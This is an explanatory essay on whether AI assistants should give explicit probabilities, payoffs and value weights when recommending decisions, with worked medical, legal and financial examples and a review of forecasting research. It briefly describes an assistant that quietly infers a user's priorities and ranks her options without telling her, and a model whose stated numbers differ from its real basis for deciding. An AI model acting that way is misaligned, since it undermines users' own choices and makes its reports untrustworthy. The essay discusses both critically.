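# Should AI assistants state the probabilities and value weights behind important recommendations?

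## What an explicit recommendation contains

An explicit recommendation is advice that includes the numbers behind it: how probable each outcome is, how good or bad it would be for the person deciding, and how much weight each consideration gets relative to the others. Decision analysts have prepared such advice for companies, governments and hospitals since the 1960s, usually slowly and at some expense. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to generate it), can produce it in seconds. People ask them about decisions of every size. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) mentions what to cook, where to invest and whether to leave one's partner.

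Suppose a man of 58 asks an assistant whether to start a daily drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack. The assistant could reply with a verdict and reasons: take it, because your blood pressure is high, your father had a heart attack at 60, and serious side effects are rare. It could hedge: the drug is probably worth taking, since your risk is fairly high and side effects are unlikely to trouble you. Or it could write the numbers out (the figures are illustrative):

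- Over the next ten years, the chance of a heart attack is 15% without the drug and 12% with it.
- The drug adds a 1% chance of a serious bleed.
- On a health scale from 0 to 100, a heart attack and a serious bleed both score 0, and ten years with neither scores 100.
- Health carries 99% of the weight in the decision, and freedom from a daily pill carries 1%.
- Verdict: take the drug, which scores 86.1 against 85.2 for going without.

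The verdict is the same each time, but the man can do different things with it. If he is given only reasons, he can't tell whether his father's heart attack moved the estimate by one percentage point or by ten. "Fairly high" might mean 5% to him and 30% to his wife. If he is given the numbers, he can object that his doctor put the risk at 8%, or that a weight of 1% is too low for how much he hates taking pills.

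### Probabilities, payoffs and weights

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for how likely an outcome is given the available information. A *stated probability* is one that a model writes in its answer, and it is the only kind an ordinary user sees. Researchers can also read probabilities from inside a model. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, describe both methods. Researchers can ask the model for a number, or they can pose a multiple-choice question and look up the probability the model gives to "A" and to "B" as the next piece of text.

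A *payoff* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding. Its technical name is utility, or loss when higher numbers mean worse outcomes. The zero point is arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so only differences between payoffs matter.

Probabilities and payoffs together give the *expected value* of an option, its average payoff with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

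EV = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and u is its payoff. Villiger's procedure is to judge the value and probability of each outcome an option could lead to, multiply each value by its probability, and add the results, then do the same for the other options and rank them. For the man considering the heart drug, going without it gives an expected health score of 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 100 = 85. Taking it leaves a 13% chance of a bad event (12% plus 1%, ignoring the tiny chance of both), so the expected score is 87.

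This calculation first requires knowing the options and what each could lead to. Villiger counts these among the four beliefs a rational choice needs, alongside the probabilities and the values. If the assistant overlooks a second drug that carries no bleeding risk, better estimates for the first drug will not correct the advice.

Most personal decisions also involve several considerations that share no natural unit. A *value weight* is a number for how much one of them, such as income or free time, counts against the others. The standard way to combine them is a weighted sum, which the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives as:

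V = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each v is an option's score on one consideration, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is that consideration's weight. The weights add up to 1. The heart drug scores 87 on health and 0 on freedom from pills, so its total is 0.99 × 87 + 0.01 × 0 = 86.1. Going without scores 0.99 × 85 + 0.01 × 100 = 85.2. If the weight on freedom from pills rises to 2%, going without scores higher. Such a small weight can change the result because the nuisance of taking pills is certain and makes a difference of 100 points, while the gain in health is only two points. People find it hard to name such weights on the spot, and decision analysts have developed methods for eliciting them.

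Adding up scores is legitimate only if the trade-off between any two considerations does not depend on the level of a third, a condition the guide calls mutual preferential independence. For example, a woman choosing between jobs may be unable to say how much salary she would give up for a shorter week, because it depends on whether the job is in the town where her children live. The guide advises treating "it depends" as a sign that the list of considerations needs another look.

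*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model gives many people a 15% chance of a heart attack, and it is calibrated, about 15% of them go on to have one. In the notation of Cruz and colleagues, for every value r that the model gives:

P(event happens | stated probability = r) = r

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can judge from the man's 15% alone whether it is calibrated. It is also a weaker property than it sounds, since a model that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish one person's case from another's. Calibration also depends on the population. A model cannot in general be calibrated for several different populations at once, so it is fair to ask an assistant which population its 15% refers to.

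Advice suffers badly when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model still ranks patients in the right order, but a man whose risk is 40% is told 4%, declines a biopsy, and may have an aggressive cancer that goes undiagnosed.

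### The decision threshold

Many choices come down to acting or not acting, with one uncertain event deciding which was right. For these, expected value reduces to a single cut-off. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive it from the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of a false alarm (acting when the event was not going to happen) and M the cost of a miss (holding back when it was). If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal at

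p* = F / (F + M)

This is the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting becomes better than not acting.

Suppose that needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does 9. Treatment is then the better choice when the risk of illness is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At an estimated risk of 8%, the expected harm is 0.92 from treating and 0.72 from waiting, so the patient should wait. At 15%, it is 0.85 from treating and 1.35 from waiting, so the patient should be treated, as they should at 60%. An assistant could describe both 8% and 15% as "low", even though they lead to opposite advice.

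The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the formula can also be used to work out that ratio from a threshold. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and Vickers and colleagues infer that this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a risk of 20% but not below it, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times worse.

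A probability alone therefore cannot determine a recommendation. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a university must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has passed none of his courses. Unneeded support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, about 9%. Without the first cost, there is no threshold, and the correct response is to report the probability of dropping out, name the missing cost and recommend nothing. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about patients: a predicted risk of 40% is useless for a decision if no one knows whether 40% is high or low. An assistant that gives the 58-year-old man only his 15% probability and a recommendation has left out the payoffs, which are half of the calculation.

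The calculation for a preventive drug has to account for its effectiveness, because such drugs seldom prevent every case. The heart drug averts only one heart attack in five. For a man who was going to have one, taking the drug is worth 20 points on the health scale, less 1 for the risk of a bleed, so he loses 19 points by not taking it, rather than 100. If he was not going to have one, taking the drug lowers his score by 1. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Vickers and colleagues reach 5% for a drug with these properties, and 10% for a drug half as effective.

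Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that this calculation can easily count a risk twice. When the illness is itself the event that the treatment should prevent, an analyst may enter its risk both as the probability of disease and inside the payoffs. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and setting the threshold on the risk of the event. That threshold is the added risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of events the treatment prevents, which for the heart drug is again 1% / 20% = 5%. They then multiply it by how bad the patient considers the harm relative to the event, so the threshold can change even when the medical facts don't. If the man considers a serious bleed twice as bad as a heart attack, his threshold rises to 10%. If he considers it four times as bad, the threshold rises to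 20%, and at a risk of 15% he should not take the drug, even without counting the nuisance of the pill.

A third option is often to find out more first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two cut-offs in the probability of disease for a doctor who could order a test before deciding on treatment. Below the lower cut-off, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth its risks.

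### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

When an assistant writes "90%", the number may be the model's confidence that its own answer is correct, or the probability that something will happen to the user. Much of the research on language models concerns answer confidence, which *Confidence over Time* (2026) defines as the probability that one specific response is correct. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a multiple-choice question and the model's earlier answer, and asks it to rate how likely that answer is to be right by picking one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

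This makes sense for a question with an answer key. As a model gets better at geography, its confidence about the capital of Australia should approach 100%. Predicting whether someone will have a heart attack in the next ten years is different. Among men with the same age, blood pressure and family history, some will have one and most will not, so even a model given their full records would still have to give an intermediate probability. Cruz and colleagues base their case on this difference between ordinary question-answering tests, which contain no uncertainty about outcomes, and predictions about individuals, where even the best possible predictor would often be far from certain.

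The probability of an outcome and the model's confidence in its answer can differ without conflict. An assistant might be 95% confident that 15% is the right risk figure for men like this one. It might also be 90% confident that he should take the drug, even though a heart attack is unlikely, because 15% is well above a threshold of 5%. A user who mistakes "90% confident" for his chance of a heart attack will be badly frightened for no reason, and anyone who puts 90% into the threshold formula will be advised to act in almost every case. An explicit recommendation should therefore state the probability of the outcome. The model's confidence in its answer can be useful too, if it is labeled separately.

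### Where the practice comes from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency rules chooses as if maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended the result to cases where the probabilities are also the person's own judgements.

Engineers and business-school teachers turned this into advice. When Ronald Howard was teaching executives at General Electric, a participant asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied "Of course" and spent the night wondering how, according to recollections from former students and colleagues that Stanford MS&E published as *Engineering good decisions*. He named the new discipline "decision analysis" in a 1966 paper. Howard Raiffa at Harvard had independently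 arrived at the same name and used it as the title of a 1968 textbook.

In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls that his statistician colleagues at Columbia University were violently opposed to probabilities based on judgement. When Harvard offered him a post in 1957, he and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives, and Harvard won easily. Later, reviewing reports at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, he found that analysts paid too little attention to competing objectives. That work led to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which extended decision analysis from a single goal, such as money, to trade-offs among several.

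In the mid-1960s the physician William Schwartz took a hand calculator and half a dozen students on his rounds and all but drew decision trees for individual patients. Raiffa thought this was too ambitious and wanted specialists to write reference books with the trees in the appendices, but he later conceded that Schwartz had turned out to be right because of computers. Raiffa also came to regret that his textbook had skipped the steps before the mathematics, such as defining the problem and identifying the alternatives.

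Howard's ideas reached AI partly through his students. In the 1980s, when most AI researchers favoured systems built on logic, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz argued for probability and decision theory. Horvitz, now at Microsoft, co-wrote the 2026 work on decision thresholds in language models.

Expected utility remains the prevailing standard of rational choice, though Villiger notes that it has rivals. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* says that real decision makers do not necessarily satisfy its axioms. According to the British guide, the method indicates only what people should decide if they are consistent with the preferences they have already stated. The man of 58 can reject the result, but he then has reason to ask which of his numbers was wrong.

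### Three claims about the numbers

Supporters of explicit recommendations argue that the numbers improve the advice. Writing down the chance of a heart attack separately from how bad it would be makes it harder for dread of the event to inflate the estimate unnoticed. Multiplying the two can also show that a string of good reasons adds up to very little. But a calculation is only as good as its inputs, and an adviser with sound judgement and poor numerical guesses might do better without the arithmetic. Critics of Raiffa's generation complained about building a logical edifice on such imperfect inputs. Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void". That is persuasive if the alternative is a void, but an assistant's unquantified verdict may contain a good deal of information.

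Stating numbers may also make it possible to check advice. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's reported beliefs, if valid, would supply a "legible explanation" of its decisions. A doctor could dispute the 15% but accept the payoffs, or a patient could do the reverse. This check is useful only if the model based its advice on those numbers. A model might state a well-calibrated 15% but decide on other grounds, or state a poor estimate and follow it faithfully. Yamin and colleagues treat calibration and honesty about the basis for a decision as separate questions.

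The opposing claim is that numbers mislead through *false precision*, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. The heart drug scored higher, 86.1 to 85.2, but those scores depend on a 1% weight that nobody measured. At 2%, the advice would have been not to take the drug.

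## Deciding when a recommendation calls for numbers

The decision about the heart drug suits explicit numbers fairly well. Researchers have followed many thousands of men in their fifties and counted the heart attacks, trials have measured how much preventive drugs help, and a heart attack either happens within ten years or does not. Many of the questions people bring to an assistant have much less data behind them and less clearly defined outcomes. Someone who asks whether to retrain as a nurse, or whether to move in with her boyfriend, can still get an answer full of percentages, because a language model can produce them for any question.

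### When numbers could change the choice

Numbers are worth stating if they could change the choice and a wrong choice would have serious consequences. Deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't require an expected value. Villiger applies similar reasoning to the search for information, which a rational person stops once the likely benefit no longer justifies the effort. Someone about to try shellfish for the first time can use a rough figure of 3% for the risk of an allergic reaction, without reading every study of how common the allergy is.

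If one option is better on every plausible estimate, numbers don't change the recommendation. A man with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance whether his chance of a heart attack is 5% or 60%, because a needless call does far less harm than a missed heart attack. Numbers are more useful when options are close in value, since a small correction can reverse the advice, unless the options stay close on every plausible estimate. If two savings accounts come out within a few dollars of each other on any assumption about interest rates, the saver can pick either. Numbers help most when two options look close but a better estimate could show that one is much better. A patient torn between knee surgery and physiotherapy may rule out the operation if she learns that it works for 50% of people like her, when she had assumed 90%.

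An assistant also needs something to estimate from, and the best starting point is usually a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. One of Villiger's examples is predicting reoffending, where there are records of how many past convicts offended again. Developers can also check outcomes like these later, so they can collect a few thousand forecasts and test whether the model is calibrated. They can't do this with a 70% chance that law is "the right career" for a particular student, because there is no outcome to look up.

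People who receive advice tend to want numbers more than their advisers want to give them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which speakers preferred words such as "probably" while listeners preferred figures. In medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can be disastrous, speakers tend to prefer figures too, and the preference grows as the consequences get more serious. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that listeners with poor numeracy may misread the figures. The listener's situation matters as well. The man with chest pain has no time to read a table of figures, and a woman who learned an hour ago that her cancer has spread may not want to know her survival odds, so an assistant can ask her before giving them.

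### The false-precision argument

Suppose an assistant tells one user that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, based on 10,000 tosses of that coin. It tells another that her start-up has a 50% chance of surviving a law that nobody has drafted yet. The probabilities are the same, but there is much more evidence for the first.

The objection to such numbers is that an adviser should state a probability no more precisely than the evidence allows, and for some questions the evidence doesn't favour any one probability within a wide range. A single figure would then misreport the evidence, even if the adviser arrived at it honestly and it lies in the middle of the range.

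John Maynard Keynes defended the second step in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He accepted that roulette has calculable odds, but about the price of copper or the rate of interest in twenty years' time he wrote, "We simply do not know." Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) turned the point into a puzzle about bets. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", the same people choose "black or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices:

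Red over black: P(black) < 1/3

"Black or yellow" over "red or yellow": P(black) > 1/3

These people are choosing the bets whose odds they know, which is reasonable. But Savage's theory requires their choices to fit a single set of probabilities, and they don't, so either these people are irrational or the evidence sometimes does not determine a single set.

Philosophers who take the latter view describe a person's opinion with a set of probabilities. The set for the black ball runs from 0 to 2/3. James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. The person believes only what all the members agree on.

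Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) replies that someone with such opinions can throw money away. Let p be the probability of some event. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, and bet B does the reverse:

EV(A) = 15 − 25p

EV(B) = 25p − 10

Together the bets pay $5 whatever happens. If a woman's probabilities for the event range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. She can refuse each bet as it is offered without contradicting her opinions, but if she refuses both, she gives up a certain $5.

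She can avoid this by considering the two bets together, but the example still shows that a range is no use without a rule for acting on it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), which is to judge each option by its lowest expected value anywhere in the range. Someone who follows this rule refuses both bets when judging them separately but accepts them when judging them as a pair. An assistant that gives ranges should therefore consider a person's related decisions together where it can.

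### Vague words and ranges

Defenders of numbers reply, more practically, that leaving out the number does not remove the guess. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also took the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse, as with deafness compared with insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. Vague words therefore let people confuse how bad an outcome is with how likely it is, which separate numbers for each should prevent.

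A recommendation also reveals part of the assistant's probability estimate. If an assistant recommends the heart drug to a man whose threshold is 5%, the recommendation makes sense only if his risk is above 5%. This is a good argument against calling the risk merely "possible", but a poor one for giving an exact figure, because it doesn't show that the evidence supports 15% over 11% or 22%.

A range avoids both faults, provided the assistant checks whether the advice changes within it. For a range from L to U and a decision threshold p*:

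- If L is above p*, act.
- If U is below p*, do not act.
- If p* lies between L and U, the probability does not settle the matter.

Suppose the man's risk is between 8% and 25%. If his threshold for taking the drug is 5%, he should take it wherever his risk falls in that range, and the assistant can firmly recommend it. If his fear of a bleed puts his threshold at 20%, the advice depends on where in the range his risk falls. The assistant should then tell him this and mention any test that could narrow the range.

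The ends of the range are guesses too, but whether it starts at 7% or 8% makes no difference when the threshold is 5%. Exactness matters only near the threshold, and there the assistant should say that the choice is close. Rounding also helps because, according to Ulmer and colleagues, people usually understand round numbers as approximations and other numbers as exact. "About 15%" therefore conveys a rough estimate better than "14.7%".

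### Deep uncertainty

Some ranges are too wide to be useful. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. They recommend looking for a robust option that does reasonably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in the most likely one.

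Keynes's example of interest rates applies to anyone taking out a long mortgage. Suppose a couple wants to borrow $200,000 over 20 years. At a fixed rate of 5%, they would pay about $1,320 a month. A variable loan starts at 4%, or about $1,210 a month. If the rate soon rose to 6.5%, the payment would be about $1,490, and at 8% it would be about $1,670. Nobody can give them a well-founded probability for interest rates in the 2040s, but they know they cannot pay more than $1,500 a month. The assistant can tell them that the variable loan becomes unaffordable if its rate passes about 6.5% in the first few years, and ask whether they have savings to cover the difference.

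This advice includes many numbers but no probabilities. It also shows the couple the cost of caution, which is about $110 a month for protection they turn out not to need if rates stay at 4%. Whether that is too much depends on how badly they would take losing the house, which they can judge better than any forecaster.

### Values that do not fit one scale

Payoffs and weights can be harder to pin down than probabilities. Villiger calls a choice easy if the person can in principle rank the options, however much reflection that takes. In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they are not equally good. His example is choosing between becoming a physician, which represents the value of helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better,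 worse and equal.

A small improvement to one option shows the difference between parity and equality. If medicine scores 80 for helping others and 40 for pursuing truth, and philosophy scores the reverse, both careers total 60 with equal weights. If a medical school then offers the student a slightly better hospital placement, raising medicine's score for helping others to 82, its total rises to 61. If the careers had been exactly equal, she should now choose medicine. But she may well remain as torn as before, and a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot express that, because it always ranks the option with the higher total first.

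Villiger mentions other possible explanations for her hesitation besides parity: she may be ignorant of some relevant fact, "better" may be vague, or the values may not be comparable at all. An assistant doesn't have to decide among these explanations, because a range of weights reproduces her hesitation. If she finds any weight from 40% to 60% on helping others acceptable, the score for medicine with the better placement rises from 56.8 to 65.2 as the weight increases, while philosophy's falls from 64 to 56, so philosophy still wins at 40% and medicine at 60%.

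In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that people in the student's position can commit to an option and so create a new reason for it, or "drift" into one without endorsing anything about it. Chang would therefore deny that the student's remaining task is to discover her true weight. If an assistant announces 61 to 60, it treats a commitment the student has not yet made as a fact about her. Villiger points out that past behaviour won't reveal the mistake, because someone who once committed to tennis over soccer goes on choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. He suggests programming AI systems to flag possible parity when the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

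He adds that parity typically arises in life-altering choices, such as choosing a career. High stakes therefore justify more work on the probabilities, but they often come with values that the person has not settled.

### Choices that change what a person values

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes another kind of choice, in which a person cannot know what an outcome is like until she has lived it. Becoming a parent is the best-known example. Someone without children does not know what payoff to enter in the expected-value formula, and if parenthood also changes what she cares about, it is unclear whether to use her values from before or after.

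One possible remedy is to ask parents how it turned out, and an AI system could collect far more answers than any one person could. Villiger objects partly because the answers are hard to compare. Utility has an arbitrary unit and zero, so a stranger's score of 40 for parenthood is like a temperature of "40 degrees" with no mention of Celsius or Fahrenheit. Converting one person's scale into another's requires two fixed points that both share, and Villiger doubts that they exist. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the labels differently, and the steps between them may not be equal.

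He thinks more personal data would not remove the difficulty. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use an incapacitated patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment that patient would want. A version for prospective parents might count how often someone watches baby videos. But nobody could predict anything from that count without a generalisation about how people who watch such videos respond to becoming parents. The prediction therefore reflects either other people's values about parenthood or the person's own values about something else.

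This is less damaging than Villiger suggests, because the heart drug's 15% also comes from data on other people. A couple would be foolish to ignore a model that could accurately predict how satisfied they would be as parents. But they could not learn from the prediction how much their present values should count against the values they would acquire. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, which makes a calculation possible again but requires a weight for each self. As Villiger says, data cannot supply those weights, because they depend on what ought to count.

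An assistant can still estimate much of what matters in deciding whether to have a child, such as the chance of conceiving at 38, the price of a nursery, and the likely effect on a salary. It can give these estimates without adding them up.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec, a "public description of how we want our models to behave", in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). This version has five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The October 2025 version already listed "expressing uncertainty" and "providing users with the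 information they need to make their own informed decisions" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025).

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the current Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant comes close to doing this if it infers from old conversations that a user cares mostly about income and then ranks her job offers accordingly without telling her. If it states the weight it gave income, she can correct it.

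The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning.

Neither the constitution nor these passages of the Spec ask for numerical probabilities or value weights. An assistant could comply with all of them by writing "I'm not sure, and it depends on what matters to you". But calibration is hard to check in an assistant that avoids numbers, because researchers first have to decide what percentage a word like "probably" stands for. Ulmer and colleagues report that researchers do this either by rule of thumb or from surveys of how people read such words. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and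 so teach a model little about difficult cases.

### A short procedure and two cases

An assistant could decide whether to state numbers in five steps:

1. If the person is in danger or has no time, give the instruction. If the person is distressed, ask whether they want figures.
2. If one option wins on every plausible estimate, give the verdict and the main reason.
3. If records of similar cases exist, state the probability, as a range if the records are thin. If there are none, say what would have to happen, or how likely it would have to be, for the advice to change.
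4. If the person can say how much of one good they would give up for another, use those weights. If they cannot, or if the choice would change what they care about, give the estimates without a total.
5. Recommend an option if it wins across the whole range. Otherwise, say what the choice depends on.

Suppose a woman is suing her former employer and has an offer of $60,000 to settle. At trial she would win either $150,000 or nothing, and would pay $20,000 in costs either way. Her lawyer has records of several dozen similar claims and estimates her chance of winning at 25% to 45%. A trial is therefore worth between $17,500 and $47,500 on average, and her chance of winning would have to be above 53% for it to be worth more than the offer. The assistant should show her these numbers and recommend that she settle. If she says that she wants her day in court, the numbers are still useful because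 they show that, even at a 45% chance of winning, having a trial would have to be worth at least an extra $12,500 to her.

Suppose a man writes at one in the morning, after a quarrel, to ask for the percentage chance that he would be happier if he left his wife of twelve years. Surveys of divorced people cover marriages that differ from his in ways he hasn't mentioned. He hasn't worked out how much he values companionship relative to independence, and living alone might change how he feels about both. He is upset and doesn't have to decide tonight. If the assistant answered "68%", he might act on a number that has almost no evidence behind it. The assistant would do better to ask what has been going wrong, suggest that he wait until he has slept, and, if he wants to know, work out whether he could afford the rent on his own.

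## Estimating the probabilities

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to put $80,000 of savings into opening a café. There are records of similar businesses, the sum is large for her, and a good estimate could change her mind, so the question calls for a probability. The assistant can produce one in five steps (the figures are illustrative):

1. Define an outcome that someone could check. "The café succeeds" is too vague, but "the café is still trading three years after it opens" will do.
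2. Start from a base rate. In her city, 60% of new cafés were still trading after three years.
3. Adjust for the case. She has managed a café for six years, which raises her chances, but the rent is high, which lowers them.
4. Repeat the estimate in several fresh conversations and take the average. Five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 68% and 70%, which average 63%.
5. Correct for known bias. If only 70% of the outcomes that the model put at 80% in the past actually happened, the same correction lowers 63% to about 58%.

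She could check the first three steps herself. The fifth depends on a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, which usually only the developer could assemble.

### Scoring a probability

Researchers judge such steps by whether they improve a forecaster's score. The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

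Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A model that states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any true frequency p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

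The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for stating something other than the true frequency. A forecaster therefore does best by stating its actual estimate, and statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. A model that states 90% when it should state 70% scores 0.25 on average, the same as a model that always answers 50%, which requires no knowledge of the question.

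Brier scores on different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, while almost anyone can score close to 0 on whether the sun will rise.

If the woman's café closes, 58% may still have been the right estimate, so checking calibration takes many forecasts. With 100 forecasts of 70%, the standard error of the share that come true is

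√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. A calibrated model would usually see between 61 and 79 of the 100 events happen. If only 55 happened, the model was probably overconfident. A hundred forecasts can't distinguish 70% from 73%, however, and it would take 2,100 to reduce the standard error to one point. The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent. A hundred cafés in one city during one recession provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated events.

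### Evidence for the five steps

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models forecast future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* brings together 11 analyses of these tournaments and related work. Much of the evidence on technique comes from surveys of the bots' makers. A careful maker probably does several things well, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of any one technique. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a later survey covered 33 features of the bots, and none remained statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

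Defining the outcome matters mainly because mistakes here are so serious. Bot makers reported that misread criteria and unusual cases caused catastrophic misses. Some bots also treated open questions as already settled and gave near-certain forecasts. In the café example, the assistant should ask what happens if the woman sells the café at a profit after two years. The café may still be trading, as the definition above requires, but she might no longer care whether it is.

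The evidence that using base rates improves forecasts is moderate. In the fall 2025 tournament, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of winners. About a third of winners looked up similar questions that had already been settled, and none of the non-winners did. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe what will happen if nothing changes and reminds them that good forecasters give this outcome extra weight. That advice fits how the questions tend to turn out, as 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved to "no".

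Adjusting for the case requires current information. In one live test, removing a forecasting system's search access made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. The model also has to combine the information consistently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, models update their beliefs step by step in a guessing game with 40 target animals and in simulated protein experiments. In the other, researchers use a model's own probabilities to look for sets of bets that would lose money whatever happens. If a model put the café's chance of surviving at 60% in one conversation and its chance of closing at 55% in another, someone who bet on both outcomes at those odds would be sure to lose. Chen and colleagues (2026), cited in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*.

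Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, may not help. In two small prompt experiments by Metaculus, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others. A more practical precaution is to vary the order of the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses this as a test, because the same findings should lead to the same belief in any order. The assistant could mention the café's rent first in some runs and the woman's experience first in others. If the estimates differ widely, it should show her a range.

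The argument for averaging is partly mathematical. Suppose two runs give 10% and 30%, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, but the averaged forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If the event does happen, the two scores average 0.65 and the averaged forecast scores 0.64. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts, so the averaged forecast can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, although it can easily score worse than the best one.

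Tournament results suggest that combining forecasts helps. Metaculus's bots forecast each question five times and submit an aggregate, and 86% of the fall 2025 winners combined several forecasts. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against a team of ten professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. A score of 0 would be a tie. Adding weaker bots made the team worse. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

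Averaging forecasts doesn't remove errors they all share. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), models from four companies chose the same most likely result in 92% of the 104 matches. Five runs of a single model probably have even more in common. If all five put the café's chances near 63%, the estimate is stable but could still be wrong. Starting a new conversation for each run helps because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

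The usual method for the fifth step is Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

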